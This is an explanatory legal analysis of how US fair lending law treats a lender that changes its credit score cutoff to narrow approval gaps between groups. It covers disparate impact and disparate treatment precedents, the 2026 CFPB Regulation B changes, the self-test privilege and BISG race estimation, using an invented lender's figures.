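American courts and agencies have not agreed on how well an alternative must work. Much of the confusion began in employment law. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank and Trust* (1988), Justice O'Connor wrote that an alternative must be equally effective and that its cost was relevant, but that part of her opinion did not have a majority. A majority adopted her view in *Wards Cove v. Atonio* on 5 June 1989. Congress rejected that decision in 1991 by restoring the law on alternatives as it had stood on 4 June 1989, but that law was also unclear.

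Black and colleagues infer from this history that an alternative need not perform identically and may cost the employer something. This is reasonable, but Congress never wrote it into law, and courts have since applied different standards. Some have required an alternative to be "equally effective" or "equally valid", while the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law has suggested "comparably effective".

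Other agencies have used looser standards. In its 2013 housing rule, HUD refused to require that an alternative be equally effective, reasoning that the Fair Housing Act covers many practices whose results are hard to quantify. That reason hardly applies to a lender that can calculate its expected profit at every cutoff. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, suggested that an alternative need only be comparably effective and might involve minimal costs. Federal procedures for examining lenders have used "approximately equally effective", "equally effective" and "serve the same purpose" at different times, with no explanation of how cost affects whether an alternative qualifies.

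Black and colleagues support their view with a court case and two CFPB investigations. In *Robinson v. Lorillard Corp.* (1971), an employment case, a federal appeals court held that avoiding some extra administrative expense does not justify a discriminatory practice. In its investigations of Honda's and Toyota's car finance companies, the CFPB objected to letting dealers mark up customers' interest rates. In each case it named three alternative policies, all of which would have reduced the lender's interest revenue.

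Neither example settles much about cutoffs. The cost in *Lorillard* was administrative, whereas a lower cutoff brings credit losses, which lenders use cutoffs to avoid. The Honda and Toyota cases are closer to a cutoff change because the companies had to give up income, but those cases reflect the view of an agency that has since changed its position.

For the invented lender, lowering the cutoff from 90 per cent to 80 does not reduce profit, so it satisfies every version of the standard. Lowering it from 80 to 65 reduces profit by 36 per cent, which is not "comparable" in any ordinary sense. The wording of the standard would matter for the option in between, which approves only some applicants in the 65 to 80 band to reach an adverse impact ratio of 0.8 and reduces profit by 14 per cent. A court that read "comparably effective" generously might at least consider it.

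Small changes to the cutoff are the most important case, because a lender at its most profitable cutoff loses very little profit by lowering it slightly. Suppose that near the break-even cutoff each percentage point contains 6 applicants from group A and 10 from group B, and that the lender's profit is 675. The table shows what the lender could do within a given tolerance for lost profit.

| Share of profit given up | Reduction in the cutoff | Extra loans | Reduction in the approval gap |
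|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 points | 0 | 0 points |
| 1% | 4.1 points | 66 | 1.6 points |
| 5% | 9.2 points | 147 | 3.7 points |

If the law requires an alternative to be exactly as profitable, this argument fails against a lender already using its most profitable cutoff. If the law allows any loss of profit, almost every such lender has a less discriminatory alternative, though the improvement may be trivial. Laufer and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum improvement, partly because finding the least discriminatory model can be computationally impractical, while finding one close to it is feasible. A minimum would also prevent lawsuits over alternatives that narrow the approval gap by only a fraction of a percentage point.

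A tolerance also needs a fixed starting point. If a court measured the loss from whatever cutoff the lender was using, a plaintiff could win a change that reduced profit by 1 per cent, then return the next year and ask for another. Measuring from the most profitable cutoff avoids this. Gillis and colleagues, whose method lets the user set the tolerance, say the law needs to clarify how large it can be.

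### The same practice or a different business

Lenders can object that a lower cutoff means lending to people they have chosen not to serve, so it isn't another way of doing the same thing. If a lender's legitimate interest is a low-risk loan book, an alternative that makes the book riskier doesn't serve that interest, even if expected profit is the same.

The invented lender's figures partly support this objection. With a cutoff of 90 per cent it earns 675 on 1,050 loans. With a cutoff of 80 per cent it has to fund 350 more loans to earn the same amount, so profit per loan falls by a quarter. Its profit also becomes less predictable. If borrowers default independently, the standard deviation of profit is 42 at the higher cutoff and 56 at the lower one. In a recession many borrowers default together, so the real difference could be much larger. In its 2015 housing decision the Supreme Court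 also said that businesses need latitude to consider market factors, and warned against using disparate impact to override valid priorities.

The opposite view is that the cutoff is only a means to an end. Lenders choose it by weighing revenue against losses, as the FDIC describes, and they move it when conditions change. The product, the price and the scoring model stay the same when the cutoff falls from 90 per cent to 80. A lender that says its purpose is profit can't object to a cutoff that earns the same profit. Otherwise, any lender could defeat an alternative at the third step of a disparate impact case by describing its present choices as its purpose.

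The lender's conduct elsewhere is a fair way to decide between these views. A bank has good evidence that low-risk lending is its business if it limits risk in all its products, holds little capital and set its target before anyone complained. Its case is much weaker if it refuses applicants at 80 per cent for one credit card but approves them for another. Capital limits would matter too, because a lender that can fund only 1,050 loans can't add 350 more.

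The published definitions reflect this disagreement. Because Gillis and colleagues hold both error rates fixed, they in effect accept the lender's choice of how much risk to take as part of its business interest. Under a test based on utility, that choice is open to challenge. Laufer and colleagues set wider challenges aside for clarity, but note that a plaintiff could propose an alternative that doesn't involve a predictive model.

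### Cutoffs in lending disputes

No court appears to have required a lender to adopt a different credit score cutoff. The evidence about how courts would treat a claim seeking one comes from an official comment, a settlement and a set of complaints.

Under the minimum-income example in the old commentary on Regulation B, an income requirement for an overdraft was probably lawful if income was related to creditworthiness for that amount of credit. Most credit score cutoffs would easily meet that standard because scores predict default, but this doesn't show that 90 per cent is a better cutoff than 80. The reference to the amount of credit comes closer to addressing where the cutoff should be, since a minimum income of $60,000 might be sensible for a large loan but indefensible for a $500 overdraft. The example was removed from the commentary in July 2026 with the rest of the effects test.

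The settlement involved a minimum loan size. From 2006 to mid-2011, Luther Burbank Savings, a Californian bank, would not make loans under $400,000 in its wholesale programme for single-family homes. In a complaint filed on 12 September 2012, the Justice Department alleged that this had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic borrowers. In the Los Angeles area, they received 5.8 per cent of the bank's single-family mortgages but 31.8 per cent of those made by comparable lenders. Neighbourhoods where most residents were not white received 5.2 per cent of the bank's loans but 41.7 per cent of its competitors'. The department also alleged that the bank knew its policy was causing these disparities.

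The bank had already lowered its minimum from $400,000 to $20,000 in June 2011. It settled for $2 million, including $1.1 million for a programme to finance loans of $400,000 or less, and agreed not to bring back the old minimum. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Luther Burbank Savings*, a judge approved the three-year order on 12 October 2012, and the case closed in 2015.

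The two sides disagreed about whether the minimum was part of the bank's business. American Banker's *Bank, Justice Department Lawyers Clash Over Fair Lending Action* reported that the bank's loans included interest-only mortgages and mortgages whose balance could grow, and that the bank intended them for wealthy borrowers. Sandler, chair of the law firm BuckleySandler, thought the department had stretched disparate impact too far. Steven Rosenbaum, who ran the department's housing enforcement, replied that by setting the minimum, the bank told people it wanted to serve only part of the community. According to Dechert's *U.S. Department of Justice Turns Spotlight on Disparate Impact Discrimination Claims* (2012), the department held that neither business necessity nor legitimate business considerations justified the minimum.

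The case is some evidence that the government could treat lending to new customers as an acceptable alternative, but it is weaker evidence about credit scores. Loan size doesn't measure whether a borrower will repay, so the bank could not defend its minimum by pointing to defaults, as a lender can when defending a score. The government never had to prove that a $20,000 minimum would be as profitable, and no court tested either side's argument.

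Legal challenges to a lender's numerical minimum are rare. The National Consumer Law Center's *Comments to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2025) lists nearly 40 federal mortgage discrimination cases from 1995 to 2025 and describes only Luther Burbank as such a challenge. Nearly all the others concern the neighbourhoods a lender avoided or the prices it charged.

In December 2010 the National Community Reinvestment Coalition, an advocacy group, complained to HUD about 22 mortgage lenders. It alleged that they refused FHA-insured loans to people with credit scores below 620 or 640, although the FHA's minimum for its standard loan was 580, and that this fell more heavily on Black and Hispanic applicants. HUD opened investigations, but the complaints did not lead to a court ruling on whether the higher minimums were lawful.

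These complaints made a better case for a lower cutoff than most borrowers could. The FHA's own minimum was a ready-made alternative, and because the FHA insures the lender against default, the usual defence that lower scores mean heavier losses is less persuasive. Insurance, like good collateral, would make even the invented lender's 65 per cent band profitable. But the lenders could reply that insurance doesn't cover every cost of a default, and that a lender whose FHA loans default too often risks penalties or losing its place in the programme. Whether 640 was justified would have depended on the size of those costs.

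### Cutoffs in employment law

Employers have had to defend test cutoffs far more often than lenders have had to defend credit cutoffs. Under the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the source of the four-fifths rule, an employer should normally choose a cutoff that is reasonable and consistent with the proficiency it expects of its workforce. It may choose a higher one if it ranks applicants and those below the higher cutoff would have little chance of being hired anyway, but it should consider the adverse impact. If two selection procedures are "substantially equally valid", it should use the one with less adverse impact.

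The allowance for ranking fits an employer with a fixed number of jobs. Most lenders have no such limit and can approve one more applicant without refusing another, so a lender that relied on this reasoning would have to show that its funds were limited.

In *Lanning v. SEPTA* (1999), a federal appeals court considered a cutoff used by SEPTA, Philadelphia's transit authority, which required applicants for its police force to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes. About 12 per cent of women and almost 60 per cent of men passed. SEPTA argued that the demanding standard was justified because fitter officers were better officers. The court held that this wasn't enough, and that an employer whose cutoff has a disparate impact must show that the cutoff measures the minimum qualifications necessary to do the job successfully.

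The court sent the case back for the trial judge to apply that standard, and SEPTA won. In 2002 the appeals court upheld the result, so the 12-minute limit stayed. The judges were persuaded by evidence that people who passed the run succeeded at 70 to 90 per cent of the job's physical tasks, while those who failed it succeeded at 5 to 20 per cent.

Applied to credit, the *Lanning* standard would make the break-even cutoff the natural minimum qualification, since loans below it lose money. The hypothetical lender could defend a cutoff of 80 per cent but not one of 90. It could not justify the higher cutoff by showing that people at 90 per cent default less often than people at 80, because SEPTA made that argument and lost in 1999. However, the decision interprets the employment statute, and not all other courts have adopted its strict reading. A lender under the Fair Housing Act has to show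 that its cutoff is necessary to a substantial, legitimate interest, so it has more room to argue that low risk is itself such an interest.

Lenders would also find it harder to produce evidence like SEPTA's. Applicants who passed SEPTA's run were much more able to do the job than those who failed, whereas repayment rates fall gradually as credit scores fall. In the invented lender's data, 90 per cent of people just above the higher cutoff repay, and 80 per cent of those just below it would. A real lender may have reliable figures only for people above the cutoff.

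## Whether an indirect change is easier to defend in court than a direct constraint

A lender that changes its approval cutoff to narrow a gap between groups can face a disparate treatment claim. The risk depends mainly on where the lender used group membership. The table ranks four methods from most to least risky.

| Method | Where group membership matters | Who could complain | Risk of a successful disparate treatment claim |
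|---|---|---|---|
| Group-specific cutoffs | Each applicant's decision | Anyone refused at a score the lender accepts from another group | Very high for race and sex |
| Group data used in training | The weights in the scoring model | Applicants whose scores fall because of the training | Unsettled |
| Single cutoff chosen after looking at group results | The choice of one number | People newly refused, if the cutoff rises | Low if the cutoff falls, higher if it rises |
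| Single cutoff chosen on profit alone | Nowhere | Nobody, unless they can prove a hidden motive | Very low |

Lowering a single cutoff is easier to defend than either direct method, mainly because everyone who would have been approved before still is. Choosing a cutoff on profit alone is even safer against a disparate treatment claim. But it leaves the lender more open to a disparate impact claim, because the lender never checked whether another cutoff would have served it as well with a smaller gap between groups.

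### What the credit act and Regulation B forbid

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in "any aspect of a credit transaction" (*§ 1691. Scope of prohibition*), so the ban covers a lender's choice of cutoff. It protects white applicants and men as well as minority applicants and women. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), an employment case, the Supreme Court unanimously held that courts can't demand stronger evidence from plaintiffs who belong to a majority group.

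The ban also appears in the CFPB's regulation, *§ 1002.4 General rules*. Under the official commentary, disparate treatment is illegal even if the creditor had no conscious intent to discriminate. One of its examples is a creditor that relaxes its credit standards for a nonminority applicant but not for a similar minority applicant. Group-specific cutoffs usually relax them for minority applicants instead. If the invented lender lowers only group B's cutoff from 80 per cent to 65, it refuses 120 people in group A whose scores it would accept from group B. Each of them can use the lender's written policy to prove the difference in treatment.

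A good motive would not make it lawful for a lender to set different cutoffs by race or sex. In *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), the Supreme Court held that an employer's explicit sex-based rule was disparate treatment whatever the motive. That year, Congress also amended the employment discrimination statute to forbid employers to "use different cutoff scores" for tests on the basis of race or sex. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no such provision, but its general ban on discrimination leads to the same result.

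There are exceptions for age. A lender may use age in a statistically sound scoring system as long as it doesn't count an elderly applicant's age against them, and the CFPB allows any system to favour applicants aged 62 or over. A lower cutoff for them is therefore lawful. But older people tend to have the highest credit scores, so they need a lower cutoff least, and the exception doesn't help young applicants.

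Special purpose credit programmes used to be a wider exception. A for-profit lender could write a plan to serve people it would probably refuse under its usual standards, and could limit the programme to people of a particular race or sex. Since July 2026, the CFPB has barred for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex in this way. They can still use religion, marital status, age or income from public assistance, but only with evidence that they would otherwise have refused each borrower because of that characteristic. Critics objected that no lender would sign a statement to that effect, since it would amount to confessing to discrimination. The Act still exempts programmes that a law expressly authorises for economically disadvantaged people, and some that nonprofit organisations run.

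### Group data in training

Whether a lender may use group data to train a model is a harder question, and it depends on what the regulation means by "system". According to the CFPB, a creditor may not "take a prohibited basis into account in any system of evaluating" applicants' creditworthiness. If the "system" is only the finished model, a lender can train with group data as long as it leaves group membership out of the model. If the word also covers how the lender built the model, a fairness penalty that uses group data breaks the rule. The commentary on scoring systems somewhat supports the narrower reading, because it bars lenders from using any protected attribute except age "as a variable", which normally means an input to the score. No court appears to have settled the question.

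Training also causes some applicants to lose loans. In the earlier example, the model that favours renters leads the lender to refuse 150 homeowners in the 80 per cent band, 100 of whom are in group A. One of those 100 could argue that the lender marked down home ownership because homeowners are more often in group A. The lender would reply that it treated all homeowners alike, including the 50 in group B. That reply has some force, but home ownership is unrelated to repayment in this example, so the lender couldn't give a credit reason for the change.

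Some training methods are easier to defend in court than others. A lender that reweighs its data because one group is missing from its records can say that it is correcting an error. A penalty on the gap in approval rates is harder to defend on that ground. A lender that trains several models without group data and then picks the one with the smallest gap is in much the same legal position as a lender choosing among cutoffs, except that switching models can deny loans to some applicants who would otherwise have been approved.

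### The case that a single cutoff is safe

A single cutoff treats equal scores alike, so a refused applicant can't point to someone in another group who was approved with the same or a lower score. Without direct evidence of motive, plaintiffs usually try to prove disparate treatment by finding such a person.

A cutoff change also moves every affected decision in the same direction, so it can't take a loan from one applicant and give it to another. When the invented lender lowers its cutoff from 80 per cent to 65, 320 people gain loans and nobody loses one. Anyone in the 40 per cent band would have been refused either way. This matters because, as the CFPB notes, only an "aggrieved applicant" can bring a private case under the credit act. A separate federal law from 1866, now Section 1981, bans race discrimination in private contracts, including loans. In *Comcast v. National Association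 of African American-Owned Media* (2020), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs under that law to show that they would have got the contract if not for their race. Federal agencies can sue without such an applicant, so the protection isn't complete.

*Inclusive Communities*, the 2015 housing decision, supports the lender too. The majority wrote that housing authorities could use race-neutral tools to promote diversity, and that "mere awareness of race" did not doom such an effort. It also told courts to prefer race-neutral remedies when they correct a disparate impact. Those passages concern public bodies and court orders, so they don't directly authorize a bank to do the same. But a law that holds firms liable for the effects of their practices can hardly forbid them to look at those effects. The argument is strongest for mortgage lenders, who still face disparate impact claims under the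 Fair Housing Act, and weaker for credit card issuers, because the CFPB now denies that the credit act concerns effects.

In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), Pauline Kim, a law professor who writes mainly about employment, argues more broadly that the law does not treat all race-aware model design as a racial preference. She distinguishes being aware of race while designing a model from using race to decide about an individual. Developers make many choices about data and objectives, so there is often no single correct model whose results an applicant could claim as a right. This reasoning fits cutoffs well because management chooses them by judgement, but it fits less well when a lender departs from a cutoff it knows to be the most profitable. If Kim is right, the same reasoning also protects much of the training described above, so a single cutoff has a smaller legal advantage over it.

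### When a neutral rule is intentional discrimination

The main argument against the lender starts with *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts gave military veterans absolute preference for many state jobs, and more than 98 per cent of its veterans were men. Helen Feeney, who was not a veteran, scored well on civil service exams but repeatedly ranked below men with lower scores. The Supreme Court ruled against her, holding that knowing a law will hurt women is not the same as intending to hurt them. To prove intent, she had to show that the state chose the law at least partly "because of", and not merely "in spite of", its adverse effect on women.

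*Feeney* usually helps defendants, but it also makes a neutral rule unlawful if the decision-maker adopted the rule to harm a group. The case concerned the Constitution, which does not bind private lenders, but courts have used *Feeney*'s definition of intent in cases under civil rights statutes.

Suppose the hypothetical lender raises its cutoff from 90 per cent to 95 because the gap in approval rates would fall from 25 points to 20. It refuses 250 more people in group A and 200 more in group B, and its profit falls from 675 to 450. The gap narrows only because group A loses more loans than group B. A refused applicant from group A could argue that the lender chose the new cutoff because of that effect, and the lender would have no business reason to offer. Applying the same cutoff to everyone wouldn't answer the claim.

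Lowering the cutoff from 80 per cent to 65 also raises group A's approval rate, from 80 per cent to 92, even if the lender did it to help group B. A plaintiff would have to argue that helping group B more than group A is itself an adverse effect on group A. Group A's share of the loans does fall, from 57 per cent to 53, but that is a weak injury when every member of group A is at least as likely to get a loan as before.

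A lower cutoff might still hurt someone in two ways. The lender might raise prices for all borrowers to cover the extra defaults, or it might run short of funds and refuse some applicants it would otherwise have approved. In both cases the people harmed would include members of group B, but a member of group A could argue that the lender had accepted the harm for a racial reason.

### Ricci v. DeStefano

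*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) is the most difficult precedent for a lender that reacts to group results. New Haven, Connecticut, gave written and oral exams to firefighters seeking promotion. On the captain exam, 64 per cent of white candidates and 37.5 per cent of Black candidates passed, a ratio of 0.59. The city feared a disparate impact lawsuit and threw out the results of the captain and lieutenant exams. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them 5–4.

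In Ricci v. DeStefano, the majority held that New Haven engaged in disparate treatment when it discarded firefighter promotion exam results because of the candidates' race, even though it discarded everyone's. An employer could do so only with a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping the results would make it liable for disparate impact. Failing the four-fifths rule was not enough, because the city also needed strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job or that it had refused an equally valid and less discriminatory alternative.

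Treating everyone alike doesn't protect a lender if the record shows that its decision was about race, and fear of a lawsuit is a weak excuse without evidence. A mortgage lender that moves its cutoff from 90 per cent to 80 would have good evidence of an alternative, because profit is 675 at both cutoffs. Its evidence would be much weaker for a move from 80 to 65, which would cut profit by 36 per cent. A card issuer that accepts the CFPB's reading of the credit act has no federal disparate impact liability to avoid. It would have to rely on state law, and a federal court might not accept a state law duty as an excuse for violating a federal statute.

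Other parts of *Ricci* are harder to apply to lending. The firefighters had studied for months, taken the exam under announced rules and lost their chance of promotion when New Haven threw out the results. Applicants lose nothing when a lender lowers its cutoff. The Court also said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. A lender that sets a new cutoff for future applicants is closer to designing a test than to throwing out its results. A lender that raises its cutoff after people have applied, and refuses those who met the old one, is much closer to doing what New Haven did.

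### Students for Fair Admissions

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against admissions systems at Harvard and the University of North Carolina that counted race in some applicants' favour. By analogy, the decision would rule out approval cutoffs that differ by race, because they make race decisive for applicants near the line. In 2024, a federal appeals court applied similar reasoning to private finance when it blocked the Fearless Fund, a venture capital firm, from running a grant contest open only to businesses owned by Black women. The court found that the contest probably violated Section 1981.

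The passage most relevant to a single cutoff is the majority's warning that universities may not use application essays "or other means" to recreate the system it had just struck down, since "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly". A plaintiff could make the same argument against a lender that lowers its cutoff for everyone because it can't lawfully lower group B's alone. But a single lower cutoff does not recreate separate cutoffs. An essay can reveal an applicant's race to the person deciding, whereas the invented lender gives the same answer to anyone who scores 65 per cent. And 120 of the 320 people it newly approves belong to group A.

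The legal setting also differs. The decision rests on the Equal Protection Clause, which binds governments, and on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers programmes that receive federal financial assistance. Neither applies to most private lending. The Court also stressed that college admissions are "zero-sum", so that an advantage for some applicants comes at others' expense, whereas commenters on the CFPB's rule pointed out that credit usually isn't zero-sum.

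### The school admissions cases

Two appeals courts have considered whether a public body may choose neutral criteria partly for their effect on racial diversity. Both allowed it.

In 2020, the school board in Fairfax County, Virginia, dropped the entrance exam for Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology, reserved places for the top 1.5 per cent of pupils at each middle school, and gave credit for circumstances such as a low family income. Admissions staff did not know applicants' race. Asian American students' share of offers fell from 73 per cent to 54 per cent, and a group of parents sued. In *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), the Fourth Circuit ruled for the board. It found no adverse impact on Asian American students, because they made up about 49 per cent of applicants and received 54 per cent of offers. It also held that wanting to improve access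 for underrepresented groups was different from wanting to harm Asian American students.

Boston suspended the entrance exam for its three selective schools during the pandemic. It gave a fifth of the places to the students with the best grades citywide and the rest to those with the best grades in each zip code, starting with the poorest. White and Asian American students' share of places fell but still exceeded their share of the city's school-age children. In *Boston Parent Coalition for Academic Excellence v. School Committee for the City of Boston* (2023), the First Circuit upheld the plan and found nothing in *Students for Fair Admissions* that forbade it.

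The Supreme Court declined to hear either case. Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, dissented both times, calling the Fairfax ruling "patently incorrect". He objected that it would let a school reduce a group's success on purpose as long as the group still did better than others. The lower courts don't fully agree. In 2024 the Second Circuit revived a challenge to a New York programme that admitted disadvantaged students who had narrowly missed the cutoff for selective high schools. The city had limited the programme to students from poorer schools. The court held that, if the plaintiffs could prove a discriminatory motive, harm to any individual would be enough, even if their group as a whole did no worse.

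These decisions bind only the courts in their own regions, and they concern public schools and the Constitution. The distinction between wanting one group to do better and wanting another to do worse carries over to lending. The lender's position is stronger than the schools' because schools have a fixed number of places. A lower single cutoff would pass the Fourth Circuit's test because group A would still have the higher approval rate. It would probably also survive Justice Alito's objection and pass the Second Circuit's test, since no individual would do worse.

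Lower cutoffs for poorer neighbourhoods, like those that Meursault and colleagues simulated, are more vulnerable to legal challenge. The lender could refuse an applicant in a richer area whose score it would accept a few streets away. Neighbourhood income isn't a protected attribute, so this is lawful if the lender's aim is to serve poorer areas. If its records show that it chose neighbourhoods for their racial composition, the New York case is the closest comparison.

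### Neutral criteria under federal policy since 2025

The Justice Department's *Guidance for Recipients of Federal Funding Regarding Unlawful Discrimination* (2025), a memo from the Attorney General dated 29 July, is stricter than the school decisions. It treats a neutral criterion as an unlawful proxy if an organisation selects it because it correlates with a protected attribute, or uses it to advantage or disadvantage people because of one. Its examples include recruiting in particular areas mainly because of their racial make-up. It also says that "intent to influence demographic representation" risks breaking federal law, even when the means are neutral, and it recommends universal criteria applied without demographic goals.

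By that standard, lowering the cutoff for all applicants is a legal problem if the lender's goal is to raise Black approval rates. But the memo has limited force, because it addresses organisations that receive federal funds and the Justice Department describes its recommended practices as non-binding. Title VI doesn't count insurance or guarantees as federal assistance, so a bank isn't covered just because the FDIC insures its deposits. Harvard Law School's *Environmental Justice Tracker* (2025) describes the memo as reinterpreting the law to forbid conduct previously understood to be legal. A court would have to decide the question itself, and the Fairfax and Boston rulings conflict with the memo's position.

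The memo matters to lenders mainly because the CFPB used its language in 2026 regulatory commentary on proxies. That language condemns neutral criteria "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on protected characteristics. The word "advantaging" creates a risk for a lender trying to narrow a gap because it covers an intention to help a group, whereas under *Feeney* a plaintiff had to show an intention to cause an adverse effect.

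But the commentary also requires the neutral criterion to function as a proxy, and a cutoff on a valid credit score is a poor proxy for group membership. Group B makes up half of the invented lender's applicants and 62.5 per cent of the people it newly approves with a 65 per cent cutoff. It makes up 75 per cent of the renters whom the retrained model favours in the 80 per cent band, and renting does not help predict repayment. The retrained model is therefore more vulnerable under the commentary than the cutoff is.

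The CFPB rejected disparate impact claims under the credit act partly because it feared that the threat of liability would lead lenders to consider protected attributes when they developed policies, which it called contrary to the Act's purposes. It also argued that lenders might have to balance outcomes by race, and quoted Justice Scalia's remark in *Ricci* that disparate impact law puts a "racial thumb on the scales". Opponents replied that the CFPB had given no examples of lenders doing this. The new rule itself does not forbid lenders to examine approval rates by group, but a refused applicant could quote the CFPB's reasoning against a lender that used those rates to choose its cutoff.

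Several lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could still use proxy analysis, which here means estimating applicants' race or sex to check the lender's own results. Others asked for assurance that they could keep evaluating how their policies affect different groups, because other laws still allow disparate impact claims. The CFPB declined to add this guidance, saying that it would be too detailed for a regulation and that the agency had neither the authority nor the expertise to tell lenders how to comply with other laws.

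The law firm Husch Blackwell's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, interprets the rule as a signal that such analysis may continue. That is a reasonable guess about enforcement, but the CFPB gave no such assurance in its reply. The CFPB also refused to confirm that statistical gaps alone can't prove disparate treatment, and left that question to the courts.

### How business reasons change the position

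Courts rarely have an admission of motive, so they infer it from other evidence. In *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), the Supreme Court listed possible evidence of a hidden purpose, including the events leading up to a decision, departures from normal procedure and statements made at the time. The Court added that a public body with a partly improper motive could still win by proving that it would have made the same decision without that motive. A lender in a similar dispute would want to show that it chose its cutoff for profit.

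| Change of cutoff | Loans gained or lost | Change in profit | Does profit explain the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% to 80% | 800 gained | +225 | Yes |
| 90% to 80% | 350 gained | 0 | It allows the change but doesn't require it |
| 80% to 65% | 320 gained | −240 | No |
| 90% to 95% | 450 lost | −225 | No |

The lender could easily defend lowering the cutoff from 95 per cent to 80, even if it first noticed the problem while looking at group results. Lowering it from 90 to 80 is less clear. Profit is the same at both cutoffs, so the smaller gap may have decided the choice, and the lender couldn't prove that it would have made the change anyway. It could still point to other reasons, such as gaining 350 customers who might borrow again.

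The move from 80 to 65 looks most like pursuit of a racial goal, because the lender gave up 240 to make it. The lender might have had a lawful reason for accepting the loss, such as the Community Reinvestment Act or a plan to grow, but the record would have to support it. Even without such a reason, the lender is protected from most private claims because no applicant was injured. The move from 90 to 95 has no such reason behind it, and it did injure applicants.

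The lender's records from the time of the decision therefore matter. Minutes recording that the committee must get the Black approval rate to 80 per cent of the white rate would resemble a quota, which the Supreme Court warned against in *Inclusive Communities*. It would be safer to record that the committee compared profit, losses and approval rates at several cutoffs and chose one that met its business needs with a smaller approval gap. The Justice Department similarly advises organisations to document legitimate reasons for any criterion that might correlate with a protected attribute.

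The lender's record of why it changed the cutoff has to be true. Under the commentary on Regulation B, treating applicants differently is unlawful if the creditor's stated reason is a pretext, and a business case written after the decision would be evidence of pretext. Deleting every mention of group results would also hurt the lender in a disparate impact case, where it may need to show that it looked for alternatives. Massachusetts faulted Earnest, the student loan company, for failing to test its models.

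### The self-test privilege

Congress created a privilege in 1996 for lenders that test themselves for discrimination. The Federal Reserve (1997) described it as an incentive because it assures lenders that evidence of discrimination they voluntarily produce will not be used against them if they meet certain conditions. The privilege usually doesn't cover a lender's study of how different cutoffs affect different groups.

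Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*, a self-test is privileged only if it produces new information that no one could derive from the lender's loan or application files. Sending fictitious applicants to a branch or surveying mortgage applicants qualifies. A statistical analysis of existing loan files does not, even if the lender has summarised or reorganised the data. Underwriting standards and loan committee minutes aren't privileged either. A plaintiff could therefore probably obtain a table of approval rates by group at each cutoff that the lender drew up from past applications, even if the lender estimated race from the names and addresses in those applications.

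A card issuer's survey of applicants' race or sex might qualify for the self-test privilege because it would create new data. The FDIC's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)*, a chapter for examiners, confirms that a self-test is one of the few occasions on which an issuer may ask applicants for this information. The privilege also covers analysis of the results, but the lender must design and use the test specifically to check its compliance with the act. If it also uses the answers to choose a cutoff, it may lose protection for that part of the work. The regulation separately bars lenders from considering such information when they evaluate creditworthiness, which would rule out using it to train a model.

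The 2026 rule narrows the privilege further. If the credit act doesn't cover disparate impact, studying whether a neutral cutoff causes it doesn't test compliance with the act, though a lender could have argued before July 2026 that it did. For mortgages, HUD adopted a matching privilege under the Fair Housing Act, where disparate impact claims remain possible. But the Federal Reserve describes the two agencies' rules as consistent, so an analysis of existing mortgage files would face the same obstacle.

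If a self-test shows that a violation more likely than not occurred, the lender keeps the privilege only if it takes appropriate corrective action. The CFPB says this may include changing the policies that contributed to the likely violation. This supports the lender in one respect, since lenders are expected under the regulation to look for discrimination and then revise their policies. Taking corrective action is not an admission of a violation.

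The self-test privilege is hard to use in a lender's own defence. A lender that discloses any of the results to rebut a charge under the credit act loses the privilege, so it can't reveal only the favourable ones. It may still say that it ran a self-test. It can also claim attorney-client privilege for legal advice about a proposed cutoff, although that would not protect the underlying approval figures or the business decision. The self-test privilege doesn't apply to a lawsuit filed only under a state's fair lending law, which is where a card issuer is now most likely to face a disparate impact claim.

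## How a lender searches for a cutoff and checks that the gain lasts

To choose a cutoff that narrows a gap between groups, a lender has to work out which group each applicant belongs to and check whether the improvement will last or is due to chance in the sample.

### Building the test sample

The sample should cover everyone who applied in a recent period, including those the lender refused. The lender uses the older applications to choose a cutoff and holds back the newest to check it. Repayment figures have to come from earlier loans. For example, in December 2026, a lender that counts defaults over two years has full repayment records only for loans made before the end of 2024, and it has none for the people it refused.

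The best public example of such testing comes from Upstart, a company that scores and prices personal loans for banks and investors. The civil rights law firm Relman Colfax monitored its model from 2020 to 2024 and published four reports, starting with *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021). Relman Colfax gave every applicant in the test the same loan size and term so that differences in their requests wouldn't affect the results. It also left out people who failed the partner banks' own minimum requirements, because it wanted to test only Upstart's model. A lender testing its whole approval policy should keep those people in.

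### Estimating race from names and addresses

A lender outside the mortgage market can estimate applicants' sex from their first names, using Social Security records. The common method for estimating race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which starts with the racial make-up of people who share the applicant's surname and adjusts it for where the applicant lives.

Suppose 30 per cent of people with a certain surname are Black and 70 per cent are white, and the applicant's neighbourhood contains four times as large a share of the country's Black population as of its white population. Multiplying gives 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for Black and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for white, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 1.2/(1.2 + 0.7), or 63 per cent.

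Relman Colfax counted people in proportion to these probabilities, so this applicant would count as 0.63 of a Black applicant and 0.37 of a white one. Another approach assigns people to a group only if the probability reaches a minimum such as 80 per cent, which would leave this applicant out. Relman Colfax did not test for disparities affecting American Indians, Alaska Natives or multiracial people, because the estimates for them were too unreliable.

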